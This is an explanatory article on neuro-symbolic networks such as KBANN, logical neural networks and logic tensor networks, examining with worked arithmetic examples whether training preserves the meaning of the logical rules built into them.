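# Does training preserve the meaning of logic built into neuro-symbolic networks?

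## What happens when rules are built into a network and the network is trained?

Neuro-symbolic networks are neural networks built partly or wholly from logical formulas. An ordinary neural network stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them why the network gave a particular answer. In a neuro-symbolic network, the units are named after parts of a formula ("smokes", "and", "has cancer"), so a person can read the formula and, in principle, know what the network computes. But training changes the network's numbers without changing the names, and researchers have disagreed since the early 1990s about how well the names still fit afterwards.

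### Logic and neurons

An atom is the smallest statement that can be true or false, such as "Alice smokes" or "Alice is a friend of Bob". A predicate is the property or relation in an atom, here "smokes" or "is a friend of". Connectives (and, or, not, if-then) join atoms into longer statements, and quantifiers ("for all", "there is") make a statement general, as in "for all people, if they smoke, they have cancer". A rule is an if-then statement with one or more conditions and one conclusion. The formulas that the designers put into a network are its knowledge base.

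In classical logic, every statement has the truth value 1 (true) or 0 (false). Neural networks learn by small adjustments, which these two values don't allow, so most neuro-symbolic systems borrow from fuzzy logic. In fuzzy logic, a truth value can be any number from 0 to 1, and connectives such as "and" are functions on these numbers. If "Alice smokes" has the value 0.8 and "Bob smokes" has 0.5, then "Alice smokes and Bob smokes" has the value 0.5 if "and" takes the smaller number, or 0.4 if it multiplies them. The two versions of "and" give the same result when every input is 0 or 1.

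A neuron, or unit, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and subtracts a threshold. It then maps the result, x, to a value between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped function, usually the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−x). The output is close to 1, and the unit is "on", when the weighted sum is well above the threshold, and close to 0 when the sum is well below it.

Gradient descent is the usual way to train a network of such units. The training program runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error, works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower that error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Backpropagation makes this calculation possible in networks with several layers. None of these steps uses the names given to the units.

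### How a gate can drift

In *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1994) show how to turn a rule such as "A if B and C" into a neuron. Each condition gets a weight of 4, a value they found to work well in practice, and the threshold is 4 × (P − ½), where P is the number of conditions. With two conditions the threshold is 6, so the neuron computes "and". If B and C are both true, the sum is 8 and the neuron switches on. If only one is true, the sum is 4 and it stays off.

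Now suppose that the training examples include many cases in which B is true, C is false, and A is nevertheless true. The unit outputs 0.12 where it should output 1. With the error measure that Towell and Shavlik use, the correction to each weight is proportional to the error times the input on that link. The input from C is 0, so C's weight stays put and B's weight rises. Suppose there are also cases in which C is true, B is false and A is false. They push C's weight down. After many such steps the weights might stand at 6.5 and 2. (The threshold would move too in a real run; it stays at 6 here to keep the arithmetic simple.)

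| B | C | Output with weights 4 and 4 | Output with weights 6.5 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| false | true | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| true | false | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| true | true | 0.88 | 0.92 |

B alone now switches A on, and C makes no difference to whether the unit is on or off. The unit therefore computes "A if B", although it is still labeled "A if B and C". Semantic drift is a change of this kind, after which part of the network no longer computes what its logical label states.

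Two things about the example carry over to real networks. First, the damage shows only when B and C differ, so tests in which both are true or both are false would miss it. Second, the training step that made the unit's label false also improved the network's predictions, because the data contained cases of A without C.

Training can turn an "and" unit into an "or" unit without changing its weights. In the same recipe, both units have weights of 4 and differ only in their thresholds, which are 6 for "and" and 2 for "or". If training lowers an "and" unit's threshold below 4, the unit becomes an "or".

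### KBANN and the assumption of stable meanings

Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik developed KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks) at the University of Wisconsin in the early 1990s to combine two sources of knowledge that were each inadequate alone. The rules experts write are usually incomplete and partly wrong, while networks that learn from examples need many of them, and people can't read what the networks have learned. KBANN turns the experts' rules into a network, refines the network by backpropagation, and then extracts rules from it again, so that the experts get back a corrected version of what they wrote.

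In outline, KBANN turns each conclusion in the rules into a unit and each of its conditions into a link to that unit, with weight 4 for a plain condition and −4 for a negated one. If several rules lead to the same conclusion, each rule with more than one condition gets its own unit, and an "or" unit joins the rules. Without these separate units, a few conditions from one rule and a few from another could together exceed the conclusion's threshold when neither rule applies. KBANN then adds links with weights near zero between neighbouring layers so that training can bring in information missing from the rules. Before training, the network gives the same answers as the rules.

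Towell and Shavlik had to change the error measure so that training could correct the rules. A network built this way starts out with confident answers, near 0 or 1, and under the standard measure backpropagation changes the weights little when an answer is confident, even if it is wrong. They switched to cross-entropy, which does not have this weakness. They also tried penalizing every weight that moved from its starting value, which makes the rules harder to change. They write that the penalty mainly made trained networks easier to interpret, and they left it out of the experiments in the 1994 paper, where interpretation was not the aim.

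When a program extracts a rule for the unit that began as B, it has to label the unit B, and that label is accurate only if the unit still stands for B. In *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik write that almost every extraction method assumes that "training does not significantly shift the meaning of units". A further assumption is that trained units are always close to fully on or fully off. They add: "Examination of trained KNNs validates both of these assumptions." (KNNs are the networks KBANN makes.) The paper does not report how many units they examined or give a criterion for a significant shift.

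The longer journal version, *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993), uses softer wording. It reports that meanings are "usually" quite stable and mentions computer scientist Richard Sutton's 1986 suggestion that the assumption may not hold in general.

Their extraction method, N-of-M (M-of-N in the later papers), looks for rules of the form "if at least N of these M conditions are true". The 1991 paper works through a unit with seven incoming links and a threshold of 10.9. Three of the weights lie close to 6 and four lie close to 1. The method proceeds in these steps:

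1. It groups links with similar weights and replaces each weight by its group's average, here 6.1 for the group of three and 1.1 for the group of four.
2. It drops groups that cannot affect the outcome. One strong link plus all four weak ones gives 6.1 + 4.4 = 10.5, still short of 10.9. Two strong links give 12.2 without any help. The weak links never decide anything, so they go.
3. It retrains the thresholds with the weights frozen, to repair any damage from the averaging.
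4. It writes the result as a rule and simplifies it. Here the rule is "Z if 2 of {A, C, F}".

In harder cases, the method also drops any group that no training example needs in order to be classified correctly, even though a new input might need that group.

### The DNA experiments

Towell and Shavlik tested all this on two problems from molecular biology, chosen because each came with both expert rules and classified examples. The first is to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene. Its data are 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 nucleotides long. The second is to find splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts out superfluous DNA when it makes a protein. It has 3,190 examples, each 60 nucleotides long, and most of the experiments used a random 1,000 of them.

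The expert rules, taken from the biological literature, correctly classified 50% of the promoter examples and 61% of the splice-junction examples. Both figures overstate how well the rules worked. The promoter rules rejected all 106 sequences, so they got the 53 negatives right and missed every promoter. The splice-junction rules found 40% of one kind of boundary and 3% of the other.

The rules helped a lot as starting points, though. With about 15 promoter examples, a KBANN network came within five percentage points of the error rate it reached with 80, while an ordinary network needed more than 50 examples to get near its own best. This advantage came partly from the content of the rules, not just from the layout they gave the network. When Towell and Shavlik kept the layout but replaced the rule-derived weights with random ones, the trained network did worse on new promoter examples.

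The extracted rules were about as accurate on new examples as the networks themselves, and easier to read than a promoter network with some 3,000 links. On the training examples, the rules gave the same answer as the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for splice junctions. But where the network was wrong, the rules matched its answer only 10% of the time for promoters and 31% for splice junctions. There were few such cases, but the rules would be little help in explaining the network's mistakes, because they mostly gave different answers in those cases.

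These percentages also don't test the assumption about meanings, because they compare only final answers. A unit named "minus-35" could have come to stand for something else, and the extracted rules would still score 99% as long as they described the unit's arithmetic correctly under its old name.

The content of the extracted rules is more informative. The experts' top rule was that a sequence is a promoter if it has "contact" and "conformation". Contact meant that two regions, about 10 and 35 positions before the start of the gene, both match known patterns. Conformation stood for the twist of the DNA helix, which four further rules tried to capture. After training, the extracted top rule required only that the two contact regions match. Conformation had dropped out, which is the same drift as in the B-and-C gate, but in a real network.

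Towell and Shavlik count this as a success, and by their standards it was. EITHER, a program that revises the rules directly without a network, dropped the same ones, which suggests that the data do not support them. Towell and Shavlik conclude that machine learning can provide evidence about biological theories.

Training also changed the rules that survived. The original rules required a match at every listed position, although no nucleotide appears in every promoter. The trained network accepted partial matches. For example, one extracted minus-10 rule requires any two of three listed nucleotides and forbids certain others. A T at one position counts strongly in favour, while a C or G there rules the sequence out.

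Whether meaning survived in these networks depends on whether a unit's meaning is the subject its name refers to or the exact condition the expert wrote down. Under the first definition, the extracted rules support Towell and Shavlik's view that it survived, because the unit named "minus-10" still responds to the minus-10 region. The exact conditions did not survive, but KBANN is designed to change them. Its safeguard is the last step, in which someone extracts new rules from the trained network and reads those. A person who skipped that step and relied on the original rules would wrongly believe that the network checks the twist of the helix.

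Nobody knows the correct rules for real data, so Towell and Shavlik also used two artificial problems, with 432 examples described by six features, and deliberately corrupted the rules before building them in. On the easier problem, training repaired the errors, and extraction returned exactly the correct rules in four of five variants. In the fifth, the correct rules came with some useless extra conditions. On the harder problem, the network could not learn even its training examples in 7 of 15 variants, and replacing a single required condition with an irrelevant one was enough to cause this. An ordinary network with random starting weights does learn the problem when given about half of the examples. The network with built-in rules failed because the rules gave it starting weights from which gradient descent did not reach a solution.

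### When rules are missing

Towell and Shavlik list a limitation at the end of their 1993 paper that bears directly on the assumption that meanings stay stable. When a network lacks a term it needs, they write, training modifies existing terms to cover the gap, often changing their meanings greatly. They suggest that the system should at least flag the affected rules for review.

Opitz and Shavlik (1993) write in *Heuristically Expanding Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* that where the knowledge base lacks rules, "training can corrupt the original rules, even those that were initially correct". They give a small example in a later paper, *Connectionist Theory Refinement*. They built a network from a toy knowledge base with two rules for a conclusion b, then trained it on a target that contained a third rule for b. Even with every possible example, the network could not fully learn when the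 final conclusion was true, because it had no unit for the third rule and backpropagation changes weights without adding units.

Opitz and Shavlik's remedy, TopGen, adds units to the KBANN network. It first trains the network and counts how often each unit seems to be off when it should be on, and the reverse. Where a unit is off too often, TopGen adds a new unit as an alternative way of reaching the same conclusion, which amounts to a new rule. Where a unit is on too often, it adds a new unit as a further condition. It then trains the enlarged networks and continues the search from the best one. On several real problems, TopGen predicted new examples significantly more accurately than KBANN, but Opitz and Shavlik did not measure how many of the original rules remained intact.

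The new units raise another difficulty because no expert has named them. On the promoter problem (a later, larger version of the data), the average network grew from 31 hidden units to about 40. Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991), in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, had already faced this difficulty with splice junctions, where the expert rules lacked some intermediate terms the task required. They added units that each took a stretch of 20 nucleotides as input, and in the extracted rules they named each unit after its stretch until someone could establish its biological significance. Such a name is less informative than "conformation", but it stays accurate however training changes the unit's weights.

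The reports of stable meanings and the warning about corrupted rules come from the same laboratory, and they are reasonably consistent. Opitz and Shavlik report that KBANN is good at removing superfluous rules and conditions but poor at inventing new ones. Removing a condition only requires shrinking a weight towards zero, and the other units can stay as they are. The promoter rules needed this kind of correction because they were too strict. When a knowledge base is missing rules or conditions, training adds the missing knowledge to units that already have names, so those names may no longer be accurate. This is hard to anticipate because experts seldom know in advance which rules they have forgotten.

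### Three later designs

Most current work on the question concerns newer systems, and three of them come up often. These three differ in what their designers specify before training and in what training may change.

In *Logical Neural Networks*, a 2020 paper from IBM Research, Riegel, Gray and colleagues build a network with one neuron for every connective in every formula and one for every atom or predicate. Each neuron holds a lower and an upper bound on a truth value, so the network can represent "unknown" (the bounds are far apart) and "contradictory" (the bounds have crossed). The network can infer a formula's truth from its parts, or something about a part from the formula. They claim in the abstract that "every neuron has a meaning", and they expect that people can interpret such networks through their formulas, audit them by following the chain of inferences behind an answer, and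 control them by adding constraints. They note that the trained neurons in KBANN, by contrast, "do not necessarily retain logical gate behaviors". To prevent this, they restrict the weights, or reshape the neuron's output function, so that an "and" neuron must still behave as an "and" when its inputs are plainly true or false.

In a logic tensor network, formulas mostly act as a training target. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) represents each object as an array of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, and each predicate as a function, often a neural network, that takes such arrays and returns a truth value from 0 to 1. Fixed fuzzy-logic formulas define the connectives and quantifiers. A designer can write "for all x and y, if x is a friend of y, then y is a friend of x", and the system computes how true that is over the available examples. Training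 then adjusts the predicates to make the knowledge base as a whole as true as possible. The paper claims less about interpretability than the IBM group does. It objects that purely neural models "lack comprehensibility", and aims to combine the strengths of neural networks with those of symbolic AI, which uses human-readable symbols.

In differentiable inductive logic programming, training has to find the rules because the designers don't supply them. In *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, Evans and Grefenstette (2017) generate many candidate rules from a template and use gradient descent to choose which to turn on. The switch for each candidate is continuous, rather than yes-or-no as in older methods of this kind, which lets the system cope with up to 20% wrong labels. From examples of even and odd numbers, the system is meant to learn rules such as "0 is even" and "a number is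 even if the number two below it is even". Evans and Grefenstette describe the result as "explicit human-readable symbolic rules" and say one advantage of logic programs is that people can inspect, understand and verify them. They concede in a footnote that large programs become less readable when they contain many invented predicates. "Two below" is itself an invented predicate in their example, since the background facts mention only the next number up and the program has to define the bigger step.

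### Where meaning can be lost

Although these systems differ, they can deviate from their formulas in the same four places. A trained network may match its formulas well in one place and poorly in another, so each place needs its own evidence.

If a neural network computes the predicate "smokes" from a photograph, the formula "smokers have cancer" doesn't determine what the network responds to. The network might detect ashtrays, and the conclusions would then be about ashtrays, even if every connective worked perfectly. An early case of this problem occurred in KBANN, where some units took on the role of missing terms.

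Connectives and quantifiers can also fail to keep their usual meaning. As the B-and-C gate shows, an "and" can stop working as one when training is free to change its weights. Logic tensor networks prevent this by fixing the connectives in advance, but the fixed function may not match the word's meaning to begin with. If a system computes "for all" as a kind of average over examples, the result can be nearly true even when there are exceptions, whereas a single exception makes an ordinary "for all" false.

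Training can also weaken a formula without changing how it is written. Riegel and colleagues ran their network on a small invented world of eight people, with facts about who smokes, who has cancer and who is friends with whom. Some of the facts contradicted the formula that smokers have cancer. Training removed the contradictions partly by loosening the formulas, and across four versions of the experiment the guaranteed truth of this one fell to between 0.50 and 0.60. Loosening a false generalisation is sensible, but someone who reads the formula without its number will think the network follows it as a rule.

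Finally, the rules extracted after training may behave differently from the network itself. N-of-M extraction averages weights and discards links, and the rules it produced for the splice-junction task gave different answers from the network on 7% of the training examples. In differentiable inductive logic programming, a mismatch can arise when someone converts the continuous weights on candidate rules into a definite list, because a rule with a partial weight must be either included or left out.

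## When does a trained network still express its rules?

Towell and Shavlik reported that the meanings of KBANN's units stayed stable during training, but they gave no criterion for deciding whether a meaning had changed. In *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2022) define when a network expresses a knowledge base. Their definition applies to a network at any moment, so it can be used before and after training.

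### From network states to formulas

The definition uses two terms from logic. An interpretation assigns true or false to every atom. A model of a knowledge base is an interpretation that makes all its formulas true. (This sense of "model" is unrelated to machine-learning models.) When a knowledge base contains only "if Alice smokes, Alice has cancer", its two atoms allow four interpretations. All are models except the one in which Alice smokes and does not have cancer.

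On the network's side, the counterpart of an interpretation is a state, the list of values that the units have at a given moment. Only the states in which the network ends up matter. For an ordinary layered network, these are the states it reaches once the input has passed through all the layers. The comparison then takes four steps:

1. Choose an encoding map, which assigns to each state the interpretations that fit it. In the simplest map, each atom has its own unit, and the atom is true when the unit is on.
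2. Apply the map to every state in which the network can end up.
3. Combine the results. If each state settles all the atoms in the knowledge base, put all the interpretations together (their union). If each state settles only some of the atoms, keep just the interpretations that fit every state (their intersection).
4. Compare the outcome with the models of the knowledge base.

If the outcome contains at least one interpretation and all of them are models of the knowledge base, Odense and d'Avila Garcez call the network a neural model of it. If the outcome also includes every model, the network is a semantic encoding. (Strictly, it may leave some models out as long as the same conclusions follow, but their proofs usually show that the two sets are equal.)

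To see why the stricter condition is needed, suppose training leaves the "has cancer" unit permanently on. The network can then end up in two states, one in which Alice smokes and one in which she doesn't, and the formula is true in both. So the network is a neural model of the formula, and its count of rule violations would be zero. But it is not a semantic encoding, because it excludes the case in which Alice neither smokes nor has cancer, which the formula allows.

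One of the paper's examples has four objects, a, b, c and d, and two properties, R1 and R2. In the knowledge base, a, b and c have R1, d does not, and any object has R1 exactly when it has R2. These five formulas have only one model. The network has two input units, x1 and x2, which together identify an object, and two output units, y1 and y2, which stand for R1 and R2. Each output unit receives both inputs with weight 1 and switches on if their sum is at least 0.5, so it computes "x1 or x2".

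| x1 | x2 | Object | Sum | y1 and y2 | What the state settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | a | 2 | on | a has R1 and R2 |
| 1 | 0 | b | 1 | on | b has R1 and R2 |
| 0 | 1 | c | 1 | on | c has R1 and R2 |
| 0 | 0 | d | 0 | off | d has neither |

Each state determines the facts about one object but not the other three, so intersection is the right way to combine the states. Only one interpretation fits all four states, and it is the knowledge base's only model, so the network is a semantic encoding.

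Now suppose training lowers the weight between x2 and y1 from 1 to 0.3. For object c, y1 receives 0.3 and stays off, while y2 still switches on. Two of the five formulas are now false: the one that gives R1 to c and the one that ties R1 to R2.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez also allow for partial success through fidelity measures, which score a network from 0 to 1 and reach 1 only if the network is a neural model. The score depends on how one combines the formulas' truth values. The damaged network gets 0.6 if one averages the five values and 0 if one takes the lowest. A perfect score does not establish a semantic encoding, since the network with the permanently active cancer unit would get a 1.

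### Why the map has to come first

The result of the comparison depends on the map. Odense and d'Avila Garcez point out that, if any map is allowed, a network with a single final state encodes every knowledge base, because that state can be assigned to the models of whichever knowledge base one chooses. They compare this with the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that every physical system implements every automaton if the mapping can be chosen freely.

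A follow-up paper, *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025), mentions a simple network that computes either "or" or "and", depending on how one groups its states. This can happen with a unit that adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, and so outputs 0, 1 or 2. If an output of 1 counts as true, the unit computes "or", and if it counts as false, the unit computes "and".

Anyone who can choose the map after training can therefore always find one under which the network still expresses its rules. That would be true of any network, so it gives no information about this one. A useful definition must fix the map before training. Training then preserves a knowledge base if the network is a semantic encoding of it under that map both before and after training.

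This still leaves open which maps are reasonable. Most systems either use one unit per atom or, as in the example with four objects, use some units to pick out the object and others to give the truth values. But d'Avila Garcez and Odense concede that nobody has yet produced general conditions for a good map.

### Strong and soft encodings

In the follow-up, d'Avila Garcez and Odense also sort networks by how the knowledge gets into them. In a strong encoding, the designers choose the architecture and weights so that the network provably implements the knowledge base. KBANN is one example. Another is CILP, a 1999 system that feeds its outputs back to its inputs, so it can handle rules that refer to each other in a circle. The proofs typically show that one update of the network has the same effect as applying every rule once. They cover only the starting weights. D'Avila Garcez and Odense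 write that one would hope training keeps knowledge that is useful for the data, but "there is no mathematical guarantee of this", and the knowledge base may disappear.

In a soft encoding, the formulas are part of what the network is trained on, usually as a term in the error measure. Logic tensor networks work this way, as does semantic loss, which penalizes a network more the less likely its outputs are to satisfy a formula. The network starts far from the knowledge base and training moves it closer, ending in a compromise where the data and formulas conflict. With a strong encoding, the network already matches the knowledge base at the start, and training moves it away when the data conflict with it.

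Sometimes the architecture guarantees that a formula holds whatever the weights are, which d'Avila Garcez and Odense call a hard encoding. For example, a final layer that always selects the label with the highest score satisfies "exactly one label is true" before, during and after training. Logical neural networks take their structure from the formulas, as in a strong encoding, and their weight restrictions are meant to work like a hard encoding. Differentiable inductive logic programming starts with no rules to preserve, so the question is whether the rules it outputs after training are the ones it uses.

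Other results, called equivalences, show that every network of some class expresses some knowledge base, but they don't guarantee that training preserves the original one. Odense and d'Avila Garcez prove that every layered network of on-off units with positive weights expresses a set of if-then rules without negation. The B-and-C gate, treated as an on-off unit, belongs to this class before and after training, yet its rule changes from "A if B and C" to "A if B".

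*Defining Neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025) offers a rival definition that explicitly covers the semantics of inference and not of learning. It describes inference as a weighted sum, or more generally an integral, over interpretations. The logic selects the interpretations that satisfy a formula, and a belief function, often a neural network, weights them. Under this definition, only the belief function has trainable parameters, so training cannot alter a connective. This fits logic tensor networks, whose connectives are fixed, better than KBANN, whose gates have trainable weights.

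### The weights that keep an "and" an "and"

For a single gate, one can work out exactly how much training it survives. Take a unit for "A if B and C" with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t, and let it switch on when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches t. A classical input is one whose truth values are all exactly 0 or 1. There are four such inputs, and for the unit to compute "and", each puts one condition on the numbers:

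- B and C both false: 0 < t
- only B true: w₁ < t
- only C true: w₂ < t
- both true: w₁ + w₂ ≥ t

These conditions are the truth table of "and", written as inequalities. As long as all four hold, training preserves the connective exactly on classical inputs, however much the weights have changed. With the threshold at 6, as in KBANN, the permitted weights form a triangle with corners at (6, 6), (6, 0) and (0, 6). KBANN's starting point, (4, 4), lies inside it. So does (5.9, 0.2), although C's weight has almost vanished. Outside the triangle, the gate computes something else:

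| Weights, with threshold 6 and no negative weights | Example | What the gate computes |
|---|---|---|
| both below 6, sum at least 6 | 4 and 4 | A if B and C |
| B's at least 6, C's below 6 | 6.5 and 2 | A if B |
| C's at least 6, B's below 6 | 2 and 6.5 | A if C |
| both at least 6 | 7 and 7 | A if B or C |
| sum below 6 | 2 and 3 | never A |

Small weight increases break a gate with many conditions more easily than a gate with few. For a rule with ten conditions, KBANN gives each condition a weight of 4 and sets the threshold at 38, so nine true conditions add up to 36 and the gate stays off. If training raises every weight to 4.25, nine true conditions add up to 38.25, and the gate switches on with one condition false. In a gate with two conditions, both weights could rise to just under 6 and the gate would still need both conditions to be true.

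The result holds only for classical inputs. Two gates with the same truth table can respond differently to fractional inputs. If B is 0.6 and C is 1, a gate with weights 4 and 4 receives 6.4 and switches on, while one with weights 5.9 and 0.2 receives 3.74 and stays off.

KBANN's units also have S-shaped activation functions, so they can output values between 0 and 1 even when their inputs are exactly 0 or 1. With weights 5.9 and 0.2, the output is 0.525 when both conditions are true and 0.475 when only B is. Rounding gives the right answer in both cases. But if two such gates, each with an output of 0.525, feed into another "and" with weights 4 and 4, that gate stays off even though both its conditions count as true, because it receives only 4.2 and its threshold is 6.

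A whole network of on-off units still encodes its rules after training if every gate stays within its region and any added links are too weak to change a gate's output. The network then computes what it did before training. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because changes in two gates can cancel out.

### Sound, complete and faithful rules

When a network learns its own rules instead of starting with formulas its designers wrote, someone has to extract the rules before checking whether they describe the network. In *From Statistical Relational to Neural Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, Marra, Dumančić and colleagues (2021) distinguish systems that use logic to constrain truth values, such as logic tensor networks, from systems that use it as rules for deriving new facts. They put differentiable inductive logic programming in the second group, along with Neural-LP, which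 learns rules from databases of facts. The obvious way to compare rules of this kind is by the facts they derive.

Rules extracted from a network are sound if, on every dataset, they derive only facts that the network predicts. They are complete if, on every dataset, they derive every fact that the network predicts. Rules that are both sound and complete are faithful. *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik, 2022) makes this comparison for Neural-LP, and *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) gives the definitions in full.

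Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a medical example that needs only three facts: Alice has a fever, Alice has been in contact with Bob, and Bob has flu. Suppose the network predicts flu for exactly those people who have a fever and have been in contact with someone who has flu. It then predicts flu for Alice, but would not if her fever were the only fact.

| Extracted rule: X has flu if ... | Flu for Alice, given all three facts? | Flu for Alice, given only her fever? | Result |
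|---|---|---|---|
| X has a fever | yes | yes | complete, not sound |
| X has a fever and has been in contact with Y, who has flu and a fever | no | no | sound, not complete |
| X has a fever and has been in contact with Y, who has flu | yes | no | faithful |

The fever rule gives the same answer as the network on the three facts, so only a different dataset can show that the rule is unsound. Agreement on test data, such as the 99% that Towell and Shavlik found for promoters, therefore can't establish that rules are sound. Establishing soundness requires a proof that covers every possible dataset.

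Such proofs exist for some restricted designs. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (2025) deals with graph neural networks, which treat facts as links between objects, and restricts them so that adding facts never lowers an output. One can then check a rule by giving the network only the facts that the rule's conditions require. If the network predicts the conclusion from those, no further facts can undo the prediction. One has to repeat the check for cases where two variables stand for the same object. Without such restrictions, there may be few sound rules to extract, as the title of *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (2024) indicates, although that paper identifies particular outputs for which sound rules can exist.

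A sound rule can be useful even if the set it belongs to is incomplete, because it can explain one prediction without accounting for the network's others. In *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks* (2025), for example, the rule "every research assistant is a graduate student" explains why a network classified one person in a university dataset as a graduate student.

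An extraction method can describe a trained network faithfully even if training did not preserve the network's original rules. For example, a faithful method applied to the B-and-C gate after training would return "A if B", which describes the gate accurately but is not its original rule.

### Three ways for a readable rule to be wrong

When a rule doesn't fit the network it is supposed to describe, the mismatch alone does not show how it arose.

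Training may have changed the meaning, so that the rule was true of the network at the start but no longer is under the same map. This can happen only if the network expressed the rule to begin with, so it is mainly a risk for strong encodings. Comparing the gates before and after training reveals the change, and keeping the weights inside the permitted region prevents it.

In a logic tensor network, the predicates usually begin as untrained neural networks, so training has no meaning to preserve. If the unit for "smokes" responds to ashtrays after training, it most likely never responded to smoking. D'Avila Garcez and Odense mention reasoning shortcuts, in which a network satisfies its knowledge base under an interpretation that nobody intended. Their definition of a semantic encoding does not detect this, because the map takes the truth value of "smokes" for a given photograph from the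 network's own output. Detecting the problem requires checking the predicate against photographs whose correct label is known.

The network may also be correct while the method of extracting its rules is wrong. Suppose a program prints a separate rule for every input with a weight above 3. For the original gate with weights 4 and 4, it would print "A if B" and "A if C", although the gate computes "and" and has not been trained. Tena Cucala and colleagues found that the rules extracted from Neural-LP can be both unsound and incomplete with respect to the network. More training data would not fix this kind of error. Fixing it requires changing the extraction method or redesigning the network to suit the method.

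## Do the gates of a logical neural network stay AND and OR?

An on-off gate built as an "and" keeps its meaning as long as its weights stay inside a certain region during training. In logical neural networks (LNNs), Riegel and colleagues turn the boundaries of this region into constraints that the optimiser must satisfy while it fits the data. They also propose an alternative that drops the constraints and reshapes the neuron's output function as the weights change. The constraints do preserve the gate's meaning, but they have drawbacks. The alternative is easier to train, but its guarantee has an exception that matters to anyone who reads the formulas.

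### How the network computes

Riegel and colleagues mainly use a weighted form of Łukasiewicz fuzzy logic for the neurons that compute connectives. Without weights, "x and y" has the value x + y − 1, and "x or y" has the value x + y. Results below 0 become 0, and results above 1 become 1. If "Alice smokes" is 0.8 and "Bob smokes" is 0.5, then "both smoke" is 0.3 and "at least one smokes" is 1.

The weighted version adds a weight w for each operand and a bias β for each gate:

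| Connective | Value, limited to the range from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| x and y | β − w₁(1 − x) − w₂(1 − y) |
| x or y | 1 − β + w₁x + w₂y |
| if x then y | 1 − β + w₁(1 − x) + w₂y |

When β and every weight are set to 1, the connectives are the same as the unweighted ones. The formula for "if x then y" is the formula for "or" with "not x" in place of x, so what holds for "or" also holds for "if-then". Negation and the quantifiers have no weights to train.

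A larger weight gives an operand more influence, and β sets how hard the gate is to satisfy. Changing β alone can turn one connective into another, as changing the threshold could in KBANN. For example, raising β from 1 to 2 in an "and" gate with weights of 1 changes its value to x + y, which is "or".

A threshold of truth, α, between ½ and 1, determines how to read a neuron's lower and upper bounds. With α = 0.9, a statement counts as true if both bounds are at least 0.9 and as false if both are at most 0.1.

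Inference alternates between two passes. Suppose the rule "if Alice smokes, Alice has cancer" has lower and upper bounds of 1, and we know that Alice smokes but not whether she has cancer. The upward pass works out the truth of formulas from their parts, and here it adds nothing. The downward pass works from the formula to its parts. Since the rule and "Alice smokes" both have the value 1, it raises the lower bound for "Alice has cancer" to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If we knew instead only that Alice does not have cancer, the downward pass would make "Alice smokes" false. If the data include both that she smokes and that she does not have cancer, the bounds cross and the network registers a contradiction. The passes repeat until the bounds stop tightening. Riegel and colleagues prove that this must happen, to any chosen precision, when the formulas contain no quantifiers.

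Training penalises both contradictions and prediction errors. It can adjust the weights and β of each gate and the initial bounds on formulas and facts. The constraints that protect the connectives apply only to the weights and β.

### Two constraints on an "or"

For an "or" with n inputs, Riegel and colleagues require that no weight is negative and that two further conditions hold:

- for every input i: 1 − β + αwᵢ ≥ α
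- for all inputs together: 1 − β + (1 − α)(w₁ + … + wₙ) ≤ 1 − α

The condition on single inputs requires the output to count as true when at least one operand does, even if that operand has a value of α, the lowest that counts as true, and all the others are 0. The condition on the sum requires the output to count as false when every operand does, even if each has the highest value that still counts as false. These worst cases cover all the others because the weights are not negative, so raising an input never lowers the output.

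The ordinary unweighted "or" fails this test at α = 0.9. Two inputs of 0.1 both count as false, but their sum, 0.2, does not. An "or" with weights of 1.2 and a β of 1.15 passes, because inputs of 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.09, which counts as false, and inputs of 0.9 and 0 give 0.93, which counts as true.

A gate that satisfies the constraints turns clearly true or false inputs into a clearly true or false output, which can serve as input to the next gate. The guarantee therefore holds for a formula of any depth. KBANN's gates lacked this guarantee because they could pass on values too weak for the next gate.

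The guarantee does not cover inputs between 1 − α and α. *Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Logic Programming with Logical Neural Networks* (Sen, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2021) treats this gap, whose size α controls, as an advantage because it is where the gate can adapt its shape to the data. The paper also points out that ordinary backpropagation cannot enforce the constraints. The guarantee therefore holds only if the optimiser used to train the LNN can handle inequalities.

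### What the constraints cost

The two conditions limit how low α can be. Let w be the smallest weight of the gate. The sum of all the weights is then at least nw, so the conditions imply:

- αw ≥ α − 1 + β
- (1 − α)nw ≤ β − α

Subtracting the second line from the first removes β:

w(α − n(1 − α)) ≥ 2α − 1

The right-hand side is positive because α is above ½, so the left-hand side must be positive too. This requires α > n(1 − α), or α > n/(n + 1). A gate with two inputs needs an α above 2/3, and a gate with ten inputs needs one above 10/11, or about 0.91. With ten inputs, the guarantee covers only input values below about 0.09 or above about 0.91. Riegel and colleagues use one α for the whole network, so the gate with the most inputs determines how high α must be for every gate. They leave a separate α for each neuron to future work.

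The same inequality shows why no weight can reach 0. Dividing it by the bracket gives a minimum for the smallest weight, which is 1.14 for two inputs at α = 0.9 and never below 1. An "or" has to respond to each operand alone, so none of them can have zero weight. But fitting the data often requires a zero weight. If an expert wrote "A or B" and B turns out to be irrelevant, training should be able to remove B.

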